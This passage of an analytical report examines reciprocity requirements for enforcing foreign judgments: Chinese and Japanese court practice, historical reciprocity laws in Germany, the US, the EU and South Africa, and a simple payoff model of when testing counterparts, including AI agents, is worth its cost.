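A broader change followed in June 2017, when judges from China and Southeast Asia met in Nanning. Their joint Nanning Statement encouraged countries without a treaty to presume reciprocity, within the limits of their own laws, unless the other country's courts had refused a judgment for lack of reciprocity. Under this presumption, a country with no record passes the test. It would have helped Malaysia two years earlier, when a court in Ningde refused a Malaysian judgment although Malaysian law did not require reciprocity. China Justice Observer reports that in December 2019 the Supreme People's Court told judges to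 take "a judicial attitude of presumptive reciprocity".

But the presumption didn't help Japan, because the Osaka and Tokyo courts had refused Chinese judgments for lack of reciprocity. It helped countries with no such refusals on record and left the existing standoff in place. Under the rule, it also didn't matter who had started the standoff or whether the earlier refusal had been justified.

In January 2022 the Supreme People's Court issued a more detailed policy in the form of a conference summary, a record of a national meeting of judges. Such summaries "are not legally binding but have a practical impact", in the words of China Justice Observer's *China Issues Landmark Judicial Policy on Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2022). This one lets a court find reciprocity in any of three situations:

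- The other country's law would allow its courts to enforce a Chinese judgment.
- China and the other country have reached an understanding or consensus on reciprocity.
- One of the two governments has promised reciprocity through diplomatic channels, and there is no evidence that the other country has refused a Chinese judgment for lack of reciprocity.

A past case is no longer required, although it remains useful evidence of what foreign law allows. Courts must still decide each case separately.

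A court must also send its proposed decision on reciprocity to the high court above it, which, if it agrees, passes the case to the Supreme People's Court. The lower court cannot rule until it gets an answer. This should prevent contradictions like the one between Nanchang and Wuhan, but it adds time, and it means that no local court can decide on its own to be the first to extend reciprocity to another country.

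The first known case under the new policy was one that the Shanghai Maritime Court had registered in 2018. Spar Shipping, a Norwegian shipowner, had won a judgment in England against Grand China Logistics over three long-term ship charters. The Shanghai court enforced it on March 17, 2022, with the Supreme People's Court's approval. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2022), it was enough that English law allowed English courts to enforce a Chinese judgment. No English court had yet enforced one, as Hao (2022) notes in *The Chinese Court Recognizes an English Commercial Judgment for the First Time*, so Spar would have lost under the old test.

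In November 2024 the Supreme People's Court made the ruling one of its guiding cases, which other courts are supposed to consult in similar disputes. An official article, the Henan Government's *Courts help boost high-level opening-up* (2026), credits the ruling with prompting British courts to later recognize two Chinese judgments. That is doubtful, since British courts had not required reciprocity, though the ruling may have encouraged Chinese creditors to seek recognition there.

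Chinese courts now use more than one of the new tests. In December 2024, a Beijing court enforced two South Korean trademark judgments after finding that Korean law would allow Chinese judgments to be enforced. According to China Justice Observer, a Shanghai court enforced a Singaporean money judgment on January 8, 2025, because China and Singapore had reached a consensus on reciprocity.

Zhu (2026), in *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II*, reports that Chinese courts recognized and enforced 972 foreign judgments in 2025, twice as many as the year before. The Supreme People's Court did not say how many came from treaty countries or how many were divorces, which do not need reciprocity. China Justice Observer's list, which leaves out divorces, had only 120 decisions by the end of 2025, including rulings from all years, both in China and abroad. Divorces may therefore account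 for much of the 972, though the list could also be missing many unpublished rulings.

The policy could still change. In May 2025 the Supreme People's Court was drafting a formal interpretation of the part of the Civil Procedure Law that covers foreign cases, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *What's New in SPC Support for Foreign-Related Rule of Law?* (2025). A formal interpretation would carry more authority than a conference summary.

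### China's first step toward Japan

On September 26, 2023, the Shanghai Third Intermediate People's Court became the first Chinese court to recognize a Japanese court decision. *Decoding the Turning Point* (Yu, 2024) explains how it did so despite nearly thirty years of refusals.

The case concerned Shanghai International Corporation, a Tokyo trading company that ran into debt in 2019. The Tokyo District Court opened a procedure that let the company reorganize under the supervision of a lawyer, Maruhito Kondo. Much of its property was in Shanghai, including real estate, listed shares and stakes in five subsidiaries. In September 2021 the company asked the Shanghai court to recognize the Japanese procedure and Kondo's role in it.

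The court acknowledged that China and Japan had refused to recognize each other's civil and commercial judgments. It held that those refusals did not rule out reciprocity in insolvency cases, which use different procedures and offer different remedies. It found nothing in Japan's insolvency statutes that would prevent a Japanese court from recognizing a Chinese bankruptcy ruling, and concluded that reciprocity existed between the two countries.

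This narrowed the question enough to avoid the deadlock. Gruson had criticized the American Law Institute's draft for leaving the scope of reciprocity unclear, but here uncertainty about its scope let the court cooperate without contradicting earlier rulings. The conference summary's rules did not prevent this, since they exclude bankruptcy.

Recognition also carried little risk for China. Seven of the creditors were Chinese, and the Japanese plan already covered their claims. Kondo could supervise the company's affairs in China, but any sale of Chinese assets that would significantly affect creditors needed separate approval from a Chinese court.

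No one has reported that Japan has reciprocated. China Daily's *Milestone recognition of Japanese bankruptcy proceedings showcases Shanghai's improved business environment* (2025) reports that Masanori Kawai, a lawyer for the company, said he looked forward to Japanese courts recognizing Chinese bankruptcy rulings. None of the eleven cases that China Justice Observer added to its list in December 2025 involved Japan. Chambers' *Enforcement of Judgments 2025* (2025) still says that Japanese lower courts find no reciprocity with China. The Global Legal Post's *Japan* (2026) confirms that Japan keeps its reciprocity condition and has joined no general treaty on judgments.

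A Japanese court would now have much better evidence of reciprocity than the Tokyo judges had in 2015, because it could cite the 2022 policy, the English and Korean cases and the Shanghai ruling. But no ordinary Japanese money judgment has yet succeeded in China, and the Shanghai court was careful not to promise that one would.

The two governments or their top courts could try to settle the question with a memorandum, since a consensus on reciprocity satisfies one of China's current tests. Elbalti doubts this would work in Japan, where a memorandum might seem to interfere with judges' independence.

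### Whether reciprocity has become toothless

*Reciprocity and the recognition and enforcement of foreign judgments* (Elbalti, 2017) argues that the reciprocity condition is now "toothless" in most countries. Courts have relaxed it so much that a creditor can normally meet it by showing that the other country would probably recognize a similar judgment. On this view, it remains a serious obstacle only for judgments from countries with very restrictive rules, such as those that insist on a treaty or retry every foreign case.

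Japan fits this description well. By Elbalti's count, every attempt to block a foreign judgment in Japan for lack of reciprocity from 1983 to 2020 failed, except when the judgment was Chinese. Japanese courts accepted judgments even from South Korea, Germany and Mexico, which have reciprocity conditions of their own. Two countries that both require reciprocity can deadlock in theory, but a judge who asks only whether the other country is likely to cooperate can assume that it will.

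Japan's refusals to recognize Chinese judgments are also consistent with the argument, because China in effect required a treaty until 2013. *Hilton*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court objected to France's practice of re-examining foreign judgments, is consistent with it too.

China's own test is harder to reconcile with the pattern Elbalti described. In 2020, three years after the article appeared, Elbalti counted only 37 jurisdictions whose judgments China could be expected to recognize. China had treaties with 33 of them, and the other four had established reciprocity through precedent. That left out more than 80 percent of the world's roughly 200 jurisdictions, including many whose courts would readily have enforced a Chinese judgment. The 2022 policy and the *Spar* ruling have since moved China much closer to that pattern.

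Counting countries also understates the harm that the remaining exceptions can do, because the harm depends on how many people bring judgments from the excluded country. Japan's condition excludes China, and Conflict of Laws' *Mutual Recognition and Enforcement of Civil and Commercial Judgments* describes an "immense volume of civil and commercial interactions" between the two. A creditor who wins at home in either country may still have to sue again if the debtor's assets are in the other.

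## Whether reciprocity rules changed foreign law: four cases

Reciprocity conditions did not lead China or Japan to change their laws, although the main argument for such conditions is that they give other countries a reason to do so. Chinese and Japanese courts went on refusing each other's judgments for years.

In Glass's tournament of written policies, punishment could deter taking because the policy that took lost shares. But a government loses nothing directly when a foreign court turns away one of its citizens. Transnational Litigation Blog argues that reciprocity rules therefore work best when they block a group of creditors with large judgments, who then organize and press their government to change the law. If a rule affects only a few people a year and the sums are small, they are much less likely to lobby.

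*Rethinking Judgements Reciprocity* (Coyle, 2014) developed this explanation from historical examples in which such rules had worked. Its central finding, as reported in *Coyle on Judgments Reciprocity* (Cuniberti, 2013), is that a country's response often depends on how its own interest groups react. Four rules, only one of them about ordinary court judgments, show how much this explanation can account for.

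| Rule | Who was shut out | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Germany's civil procedure code, 1877** | Creditors with foreign judgments | California changed its law in 1907 |
| **U.S. chip protection act, 1984** | Foreign chip designers | Japan legislated within seven months, and the European Community acted in just over two years |
| **European database directive, 1996** | Foreign database producers | The U.S. Congress considered several bills and passed none |
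| **South Africa's insolvency act, 2000** | Foreign liquidators | South Africa designated no country in the next two decades |

### German insurers and the San Francisco earthquake

In the late nineteenth century, Germany told its courts to refuse judgments from places that did not enforce German ones. The aim was to give foreign governments a reason to recognize German judgments. The rule's most famous result came from a disaster overseas.

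On April 18, 1906, an earthquake struck San Francisco and started fires that burned for days and destroyed about 28,000 buildings. Total damage was nearly $500 million. According to James, in *Six Bits or Bust*, 137 insurance companies and 17 reinsurers had covered more than $250 million of property in the city. Many of their policies covered fire but excluded losses that an earthquake caused directly or indirectly, so payment under those policies depended on what had started each fire.

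About 59 companies denied all or a substantial part of their liability. Some were insolvent or left the California market. Others offered a compromise, commonly 75 percent of the claim. Many of the companies that San Franciscans blamed were European. The Hamburg-Bremen Fire Insurance Company drew particular criticism, although court records show that it paid some claims in full or nearly in full.

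A policyholder could sue such a company in California and win. But if the company had withdrawn from the United States, its money was in Germany, and a German court would consider how California treated German judgments before deciding whether to enforce the California one.

These creditors had nearly every advantage that Coyle's explanation requires. They formed a Policy Holders' League, which joined a national association of credit managers in publicizing which insurers had paid. Mayor Eugene Schmitz and a committee of policyholders made separate trips to Europe that fall to press for payment. San Francisco congressman Julius Kahn spoke in the House of Representatives about "honest and dishonest insurance". Few Californians had much reason to oppose a friendlier law on foreign judgments, since it would hurt only those who owed money under such judgments.

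California amended its law in 1907. Transnational Litigation Blog calls this a "spectacular success" for the German rule, because the amendment allowed Californians to seek German recognition of judgments worth millions of dollars.

*The United States of America and Agreements on Reciprocal Enforcement* (1953) reproduces the new law, which gave a foreign country's final judgment "the same effect as final judgments rendered in this state". The foreign court only needed jurisdiction under its own country's law. The section listed no exception for fraud or unfair procedure and did not require the other country to reciprocate. To satisfy Germany, California had opened its courts to judgments from every country, including France, whose judgments the U.S. Supreme Court had refused to treat as final twelve years earlier.

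It is much less clear that the policyholders got what they wanted. The 1953 article cites a letter of August 31, 1910, from the U.S. secretary of state to Germany's chargé d'affaires about German courts' refusal to recognize California judgments against German insurers after the fire. So the two governments were still corresponding about the problem more than three years after California changed its law.

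The German courts may have had other objections to these judgments, or they may not have been convinced that the new law was enough. Germany's highest court had demanded a close match before, when it refused the English judgment that Gray described in *Hilton*. Either way, the episode is better evidence that a reciprocity rule can change a foreign law than that the country with the rule will then reciprocate. A government that saw California creditors still lose in Germany after California changed its law would have had less reason to change its own.

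Policyholders could also avoid the rule by suing in Europe. Their representatives sued for millions directly in German, Austrian and Swiss courts, according to Röder's *Risiko oder Gefahr*, a study of how insurers responded to the disaster. A German court hearing such a claim had no California judgment to recognize, so the reciprocity rule did not apply. Nearly all the insurers' attempts to resist payment failed, in part because few could prove that the earthquake had caused a particular loss. Histories of the disaster put the total recovery at about 90 percent of the policies' face value, as James notes, but they don't show how much of the German share, if any, depended on the 1907 law.

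The insurers were organized as well. The reinsurer Munich Re lost 11 million marks in San Francisco. Within months its director and those of three other reinsurers were working on a standard clause to exclude earthquake damage from fire policies everywhere. Johannes Kaempf, a member of the German parliament, persuaded his colleagues to write the exclusion into Germany's insurance law. Röder found that Kaempf was secretly acting as a member of Munich Re's supervisory board. The losers on each side of the dispute had obtained a new law from their own legislature.

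California remained open to foreign judgments after the insurance claims ended. In *Bank of Montreal v. Kough* (1980), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit considered a British Columbia judgment of $842,278.75 against Jack Kough, a Californian who had guaranteed a lumber mill's debts and never appeared in the Canadian case. Kough argued that British Columbia would not have enforced a similar American judgment. The court thought he was probably right about Canadian law but enforced the judgment anyway, because California had adopted the uniform act on foreign judgments, which does not require reciprocity. British Columbia therefore had nothing to gain in California by changing its own rules.

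### Chip designs in Japan and Europe

The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act, which became law in the United States on November 8, 1984, gave the owner of a computer chip's layout ten years of protection. Designing a layout took a great deal of time and money, and a competitor could copy it for far less. Because Congress created a new kind of property right instead of extending copyright, the existing copyright treaties did not oblige the United States to grant it to foreigners.

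A foreign company could qualify if it sold the chip in the United States before selling it anywhere else, or if its country had joined a treaty on the subject with the United States. Otherwise, the president could admit its country after finding that the country protected American layouts on substantially the same basis as its own layouts, or on substantially the same basis as the American act did. The test was based on the country's law, and one official finding applied to the whole country.

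The act also let the secretary of commerce grant temporary protection to companies from countries that had not yet legislated. The country had to be making good-faith efforts and reasonable progress toward a suitable law or treaty, and its companies could not be copying American designs. This authority was to expire after three years. A government that had started work on a law could therefore get protection for its companies immediately, but they would lose it if the government never finished. Courts that can only accept or refuse a judgment cannot reward progress in this way.

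Japan passed its own chip layout law on May 31, 1985, less than seven months after the American act. On December 16, 1986, the European Community adopted a directive requiring its members to protect chip layouts by November 7, 1987. The deadline was one day before the secretary's authority was due to expire, although Congress later extended that authority.

The European deadline is hard to explain except as a response to the American one. Coyle's account fits well here too. The companies that stood to lose were large, few and easy to organize, and the American market mattered to them. Their governments already regarded chips as a strategic industry. Hardly anyone in Japan or Europe was working to defend the right to copy chips, so the new laws met little resistance.

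Two other causes probably helped. Japan was in a bitter trade dispute with the United States over semiconductors, which gave it a separate reason to remove an American grievance. Japanese and European manufacturers also had valuable designs of their own and could expect to benefit from protection at home. The reciprocity condition may have had more effect on how soon these laws passed and how closely they resembled the American one than on whether they passed at all.

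The laws mattered less than their sponsors expected, since owners of chip layouts have brought very few lawsuits. The reciprocity condition lost most of its purpose after 1995, when the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property began requiring members to protect chip layouts.

### The European database right

Europe tried a similar approach with databases. A directive of March 11, 1996, created a right for anyone who makes a substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting a database's contents. For 15 years, the producer can stop others from extracting or reusing all or a substantial part of the contents. A substantial new investment starts a new term.

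The right belongs only to citizens and residents of the European Union and to companies established there. Under the directive's preamble, producers from other countries should have it only if those countries offer comparable protection to European databases. The EU extends the right through agreements with those countries.

The United States offered no such protection. In 1991 its Supreme Court had held that copyright did not cover the listings in an ordinary telephone directory because an alphabetical list of facts was not original, however much work had gone into compiling it. American database companies thus had two reasons to want a new law: it would protect them at home, and it might qualify them for protection in Europe.

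They tried hard to get one. A member of Congress introduced a bill within months of the directive, and the House of Representatives passed a later version in May 1998. The Senate did not pass it, and further bills failed over the next several years.

The companies that wanted the law were organized and had a good deal of money at stake, but that alone was not enough. Libraries, universities, scientists and businesses that reused other people's data organized against them. Opponents also doubted that Congress had the constitutional power to protect collections of facts. Japan's chip makers had faced no comparable opposition at home. The comparison suggests that a reciprocity rule's success depends on whether the people it hurts are stronger than those whom the required change would hurt.

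The rule also hurt the biggest American companies less than it seemed to, because a publisher with a subsidiary that did real business in Europe could produce its databases there and claim the right. The companies best able to lobby Congress were therefore among those best able to avoid the problem, while a small American producer with no European office could do neither.

The right may also have been worth too little to give other countries much reason to change their laws. In 2004 the European Court of Justice ruled that it covered investment in collecting existing information but not in creating new information, so the organizers of British horse racing could not use it to stop a bookmaker from reproducing their lists of runners. The European Commission evaluated the directive in 2005 and could not show that it had helped the industry. A leading directory of databases had 3,095 European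 entries in 2004, compared with 3,092 in 1998.

When Britain left the EU, its law already contained the same database right, because Britain had carried out the directive as a member. Yet British producers can't claim the European right for databases they have made since January 1, 2021, and European producers can't claim the British right for theirs. Each side has the protection that the other's rule was meant to encourage, but reserves it for its own people because no agreement extends it to the other's.

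### South Africa's undesignated countries

When a company fails in one country and owns property in another, the liquidator winding it up needs help from the second country's courts. Otherwise the first local creditor to sue may take everything there. In 1997 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law published a model law for such cases, with no reciprocity condition. It gives foreign liquidators direct access to the local courts and, once a court recognizes the main foreign proceeding, automatically halts most lawsuits against the debtor.

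South Africa added a reciprocity requirement to the model law. Its Cross-Border Insolvency Act of 2000 applies only to countries that the minister of justice designates. The minister may designate a country only if satisfied that its law gives South African insolvency proceedings enough recognition to justify designation. The act came into force in November 2003, and no minister designated any country in the next two decades.

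Many countries would have had a strong case for reciprocal treatment. The United States adopted the model law in 2005 and Britain in 2006, without requiring reciprocity. A South African liquidator can use those laws in New York or London, but an American or British liquidator cannot use South Africa's version in Johannesburg. South Africa's refusals are wrongful on any ordinary understanding of reciprocity.

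The rule could not have pushed either country toward reform, because neither had anything left to reform. The liquidators and creditors it harmed could complain to their own governments, but only a South African minister could help them. Coyle's explanation requires that pressure on the excluded country can produce the missing condition, which in this case was the minister's decision.

The people affected were also unlikely to organize. Each foreign liquidator typically has one failed company with property in South Africa and needs help soon, so they have little reason to spend years lobbying for a designation that would benefit later cases. They can also get help without a designation.

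South African courts still apply the judge-made law they used before the act. A foreign liquidator asks a High Court for recognition, which the court may grant out of comity and convenience. In a 1906 case about an English company called African Farms, the Transvaal's Supreme Court held that recognition included the court's active assistance, and it attached conditions to protect local creditors. In *Lagoon Beach Hotel v. Lehane* (2015), South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the recognition of an Irish official who was in charge of a bankrupt property developer's estate and was pursuing assets connected with a Cape Town hotel.

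This does much of what the act was supposed to do, but less predictably. Judges have discretion over recognition, and the liquidator has to ask for each form of help instead of relying on a list in a statute. Other lawsuits do not stop automatically, so a local creditor may get to the property first. Creditors who don't want to wait for the foreign liquidator can ask a South African court to open a separate local insolvency, and the one estate then pays for two sets of proceedings.

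The courts' willingness to help foreign liquidators has limited the harm, and it has probably reduced the pressure on ministers to act. If the liquidators had been getting no help, foreign lenders would have had reason to charge South African companies more, and someone in South Africa might have noticed the problem.

Britain's 1933 statute on foreign judgments let the government choose which countries qualified. By May 1934 the government had signed agreements with France and Belgium. It had also prepared a draft with Germany, but dropped the talks after Hitler came to power. Kurt Nadelmann, who helped draft the American uniform act, said that the British had "tried to pick their own partners" and would not certify a country they disliked. That may be sensible foreign policy, but it means that a country's place on such a list may be poor evidence of whether its courts reciprocate.

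### How many creditors a new American rule would affect

Coyle wanted to predict what would happen if the United States began requiring reciprocity for foreign judgments. That depends on how many people bring judgments to America from countries that refuse American ones, so Coyle collected reported cases and federal complaints by hand. Letters Blogatory's *Paper of the Day* calls the resulting table the article's most striking feature. The table covers the number of recognition actions, the countries the judgments came from and the amounts at stake.

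Coyle found that creditors in many of the countries that refuse American judgments would lose little or nothing if the United States refused their countries' judgments in return. Without such losses, no group there would have a reason to demand a new law. Creditors from cooperative countries would still have to pay to argue about reciprocity.

The data would miss state court suits that never led to a reported decision, and creditors who used a foreign judgment only to negotiate a settlement. In a country that already requires reciprocity, the number of lawsuits also understates the number of people affected, because many creditors expect to lose and don't sue. That problem is less serious here because most American states have no such requirement, so a creditor with an Indonesian judgment, for example, had little reason to stay away on that account.

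The historical part of the argument is harder to rely on. Coyle studied reciprocity laws that had succeeded. These can show what the successes had in common, but not how often the same conditions led to failure, as they did with the database right. Transnational Litigation Blog acknowledges that no empirical evidence shows that reciprocity rules are consistently effective, and four cases cannot establish a success rate.

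A government might respond to embarrassment even if few creditors are affected. The blog suggests that a public list kept by the State Department would be far more likely to get a foreign government's attention than an opinion by a state judge in New Mexico. The American chip act worked in much this way, with a published finding for each country and a deadline that foreign ministries knew in advance. South Africa's act also relied on an official list, but the list was empty, so it could not single out any country.

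## When a reciprocity test is worth its cost

Reciprocity rules have an uneven record of changing foreign law, but a test can also protect the party that applies it. An agent that screens its counterparts may avoid some bad deals even if nobody else behaves differently. Whether the test is worth running depends on how many counterparts would have reciprocated anyway and how often the test is wrong.

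### A simple model

Suppose an agent meets a stranger once, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A share *p* of strangers are reciprocators that will cooperate with the agent, and the rest always defect. The agent can test each stranger, which lowers its own payoff by *c*. Using the test, it wrongly refuses a share *a* of the reciprocators and wrongly accepts a share *b* of the defectors. If the agent refuses, each side gets 1.

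Without a test, the agent averages 3*p* if it cooperates with everyone and 1 if it refuses everyone. With the test, it averages

*p*[3(1 − *a*) + *a*] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*) − *c*.

The first part is what the agent gets from reciprocators, 3 from each one it accepts and 1 from each one it refuses. The second is what it gets from defectors, 0 from each one it accepts and 1 from each one it refuses.

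The table shows the results for a test that is wrong 10 percent of the time in each direction. The last column shows how much the agent gains by testing rather than following the better of the two policies that don't use a test, which is the most the test should cost.

| Share of reciprocators | Cooperate with everyone | Refuse everyone | Test, before its cost | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
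| **10%** | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.09 |
| **One third** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.53 | 0.53 |
| **50%** | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.85 | 0.35 |
| **80%** | 2.40 | 1.00 | 2.42 | 0.02 |
| **90%** | 2.70 | 1.00 | 2.61 | −0.09 |

If 80 of the 100 strangers an agent meets are reciprocators, the test catches 18 of the 20 defectors, saving 1 point each, but also turns away 8 reciprocators, losing 2 points each. The net gain is 2 points. If only 50 are reciprocators, the test catches 45 defectors and turns away 5 reciprocators, for a net gain of 35 points.

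Testing is therefore least useful among mostly trustworthy strangers, because there are few defectors to catch and many reciprocators to turn away by mistake. If more than about 82 percent of strangers reciprocate, even a free test does worse than cooperating with everyone. Testing also helps little when nearly everyone defects, since the agent could refuse every deal instead.

Greater accuracy raises the test's value, but the gain depends on which errors are reduced. At 80 percent, halving wrongful refusals raises the value from 0.02 to 0.10, while halving wrongful acceptances raises it only to 0.03. A perfect test would be worth 0.20.

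Testing helps more when the stakes are higher. If 80 percent of partners reciprocated but cooperating with a defector yielded −10 instead of 0, an agent that couldn't test would refuse everyone and get 1. The same imperfect test would raise its average payoff to 2.22. An agent might sensibly test strangers before sharing its owner's bank details but not before exchanging weather data.

### When everyone tests

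These figures assume that the stranger accepts the agent without testing it. If two reciprocators test each other and their errors are independent, both pass only 81 percent of the time. When 80 percent of agents are reciprocators and all of them test, each averages 2.28 before any deduction for testing, compared with 2.40 if none of them tested.

Yet none of them would gain by stopping alone. A reciprocator that cooperated with everyone while the others kept testing would average 2.24, assuming their tests accept unconditional cooperators. If the test costs less than 0.02, the reciprocators face a prisoner's dilemma of their own: each does better by testing, whatever the others do, but together they do worse than if nobody had tested.

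### How testing affects the number of defectors

The best reason to test may be that it discourages defection, but the model leaves this out because it takes the share of defectors as given. With 80 percent reciprocators and no tests, a defector averages 4.20 and a reciprocator 2.40, so operators have a strong incentive to switch to defection. When every reciprocator tests, a defector averages only 1.32. If this weaker incentive to defect raised the share of reciprocators from 80 to just over 87 percent, the increase would make up for the deals lost to wrongful refusals, not counting the cost of the tests.

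However, individual agents would lose the incentive to test before then. Once reciprocators passed 83 percent of the population, an agent would do better to skip the test and rely on others to discourage defection. If enough agents did so, defection would become advantageous again.

The economist Robert Frank studied a similar problem among people. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), he argues that when a situation requires trust, someone whose blushes give away their lies can benefit from being known to blush. According to Living Economics' *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, the model implies that a society has more defectors when character takes more effort to detect.

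The simple model above shows the same pattern. Testing stops being worthwhile once roughly 73 percent of strangers are reciprocators if the test has a cost of 0.1, or roughly 55 percent if the cost is 0.3. A population that settled at those points would have 27 percent defectors in the first case and 45 percent in the second.

Defectors can also learn to pass the test. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes a possible evolutionary arms race, in which losses to cheats encourage closer scrutiny and the gains from cheating encourage better disguises. Under the payoffs used here, a tester saves 1 point by catching a defector, but a defector gains 4 by fooling the tester. A test's error rate among today's defectors may therefore be a poor guide to its performance once they adapt.

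### Five ways to organize a test

A 2024 post by Coyle on Transnational Litigation Blog describes five forms an American reciprocity policy could take if the United States joined the Hague Judgments Convention. Coyle discusses only courts. The AI versions in the table and the comments on them are this report's own analysis.

| Legal version | Closest design for AI agents | Who pays | Who is wrongly refused |
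|---|---|---|---|
| **Treaty members only** | Deal only with agents whose operators have signed a common agreement | Operators that join | Reciprocators whose operators haven't joined |
| **Official list** | Deal only with agents on a public register | Whoever funds the register | Reciprocators still waiting for a test, or left off for unrelated reasons |
| **Proof by the party seeking enforcement** | Require the agent proposing a deal to prove how it will behave | The proposing agent's operator | Reciprocators that can't afford the proof or must keep their instructions private |
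| **Proof by the party resisting enforcement** | Accept an agent unless there is evidence that it defects | Whoever looks for the evidence | Reciprocators that are the target of false complaints |
| **Delegation to the states** | Let each operator choose its own test | Every operator, often for the same check | Varies with the agent a reciprocator meets |

A members-only rule is easy to apply but can exclude many reciprocators. Suppose half of the reciprocators have joined and no defector has. The rule then never accepts a defector, yet it beats cooperating with everyone only if fewer than half of all agents are reciprocators. Coyle's milder versions avoid this problem. Countries that had ratified the convention would pass automatically, and others could still get onto the list or prove reciprocity in court.

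An official list lets many users share the result of one inquiry. With 50 percent reciprocators, a test that uses up 7 points earns them back after 20 meetings. With 80 percent, it takes 350 meetings, which a register with many users might reach quickly but a single agent might not. However, a mistake on the list affects an agent's dealings with everyone who uses it. If operators test separately and each errs 10 percent of the time, a reciprocator loses about one deal in ten, but a shared register with the same error rate shuts one reciprocator in ten out of every deal. South Africa's list of designated countries is an extreme case because it is empty, and so leaves out every country that reciprocates.

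Moving the burden of proof reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Suppose a strict rule, which makes newcomers prove that they reciprocate, wrongly refuses 30 percent of reciprocators and wrongly accepts 2 percent of non-reciprocators, and a lenient rule, which puts the burden on the other side, reverses those figures. If 80 percent of strangers are reciprocators, the lenient rule does 0.11 better than no test and the strict rule does 0.28 worse. The strict rule does better than the lenient one only when fewer than a third of strangers are reciprocators, which is also when an agent without a test should refuse everyone. An agent that doesn't know whether a stranger will reciprocate should therefore do what it would have done without a test.

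Making the debtor prove that a foreign country doesn't reciprocate works better in court than a similar rule might between agents. The debtor has a good reason to look for evidence, since finding it could let them avoid paying the judgment. A deal between two agents has no third party with that motive, so the agent would have to investigate the stranger itself or hope that earlier victims had reported it.

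### Getting around a strict test

Shill (2013), in *Ending Judgment Arbitrage*, explains a weakness of delegation. American states have different rules for recognizing foreign judgments, but once a court in one state recognizes a judgment, every other state must enforce it as an American judgment. A creditor from a country that fails Texas's reciprocity test could win recognition in a state without such a test, if the debtor had some connection there, and then collect in Texas. Shill calls this "judgment arbitrage" and proposes a federal statute that would let the second state apply its own recognition rules.

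The problem may be small in practice. Letters Blogatory's *Thoughts on Greg Shill's Judgment Arbitrage* questions whether it needs solving, since Coyle found that creditors bring few actions to enforce foreign money judgments.

A British Columbia court blocked a similar route, according to Letters Blogatory. The province had a reciprocal arrangement with California but not with Nevada, and the court refused to accept a Nevada judgment by way of California. It reasoned that otherwise, listing one state would amount to listing every state with which that state reciprocated.

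AI agents could face the same problem when they hire or vouch for one another. An agent that accepts anyone its partners accept is only as strict as its least careful partner. It could follow British Columbia and test the original party itself, but it would then lose the savings from relying on others.

### Is judgment recognition a prisoner's dilemma?

In the cost model, refusing to cooperate with a defector avoids a loss. Courts may have no such loss to avoid, so legal scholars disagree about whether countries face a prisoner's dilemma.

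*The Recognition Scene* (Whincop, 1999) begins with the reasons a country might refuse to enforce foreign judgments. The creditors are usually outsiders and the debtors are usually locals, so a government that enforces these judgments is usually taking money from its own residents to give to outsiders. A country that refuses might attract the assets of people who expect to lose lawsuits elsewhere, and it could tax the transfers. Its lawyers might also gain work from creditors forced to sue again. But if every country refuses, debtors waste money moving assets, and creditors have to sue where the assets are even if a trial would be cheaper somewhere else.

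Whincop then argues that recognition may be in a country's interest whatever other countries do. The state can make the creditor pay for enforcement, but a new trial takes up the courts' time. If enforcing a judgment costs the state $10 and hearing the case again costs $100, the state saves money by enforcing as long as more than 10 percent of refused creditors would sue again.

Refusal may not help the local debtor much either. If a second trial would produce the same $100 award and cost each side $10, they will normally settle for between $90 and $110. A country would also offer debtors little refuge if creditors could sue them there.

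If 30 percent of refused creditors sue again, each refusal costs the courts an average of $30, compared with $10 for enforcement. Refusing is then a loss even when the test correctly finds that the other country does not reciprocate. Whatever share of countries reciprocate, the test would not be worthwhile in itself, so its entire value would have to come from persuading other countries to reciprocate.

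The threat may also be hard to believe. Whincop points out that a punishment is credible only if carrying it out won't leave the country worse off. A legislature can make the threat credible by ordering judges to refuse, which is one advantage of a mandatory statute over one that leaves judges a choice. But whenever the threat fails, the country then has to carry it out, even if that leaves the country worse off.

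Whincop thinks the decline of reciprocity requirements counts against the prisoner's dilemma as a model, because we would expect countries in such a dilemma to punish those that refuse to cooperate. English law never had a reciprocity requirement, and most American states had dropped theirs. The evidence is less convincing outside the common-law world. Coyle notes that China, Germany, Austria, Turkey and Saudi Arabia require reciprocity, and Germany meant its rule to put pressure on other countries.

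Stevens (2002), in *Commanding International Judicial Respect*, uses two game models of the American choice to reach the opposite conclusion. Stevens argues that the reciprocity rule the American Law Institute's council had adopted in its draft was the best strategy for the United States. Lee (2009), in *Game of Foreign Judgment Recognition*, takes a position closer to Whincop's, and compares threatening other countries with reciprocity to "answering a fool according to his folly". Lee argues that countries may face a prisoner's dilemma, depending on how harmful non-recognition is, but that repeated dealings can produce stable recognition without a reciprocity rule.

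Game theory therefore doesn't settle the question by itself, because the answer depends on how much a country loses by refusing. *Should "Un-American" Foreign Judgments Be Enforced?* (2004) adds that choosing a policy requires trading off competing interests, which the political branches are better placed to do than courts. Chief Justice Fuller made much the same point in his dissent in *Hilton*.

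Steinitz and Gowder (2016), in *Transnational Litigation as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a different game, in which the two sides of a lawsuit each decide whether to corrupt the court. When bribes are cheap and the stakes are high, each side gains by bribing the judge whatever the other does. If both do so, their bribes may cancel out and leave them poorer. This shows that litigants can face a prisoner's dilemma, but not that countries face one when they decide whether to enforce each other's judgments.

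One of their findings does apply more widely. Litigants act on what they believe about a court, so an honest court with a bad reputation can still attract bribes. An agent in the cost model must also act on its own estimate of *p*. If it has no test and believes that 30 percent of strangers are reciprocators when 80 percent are, it will refuse everyone and get 1 instead of 2.40. Because it never makes a deal, it may never discover its mistake.

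### Checking the judgment instead of the country

Whincop sees a greater danger in a different kind of cheating. If a country knows that others will enforce its judgments, it may let its courts hear disputes that have little to do with it. That brings work to its lawyers and imposes its policies on people elsewhere.

Common-law courts traditionally guard against this by examining the foreign court's authority over the defendant. They enforce a judgment only if the defendant was a subject or resident of the country, took part in the case voluntarily, or had agreed by contract to be sued there. Unlike a reciprocity test, this test places the loss from a refusal on the person who chose the overreaching court.

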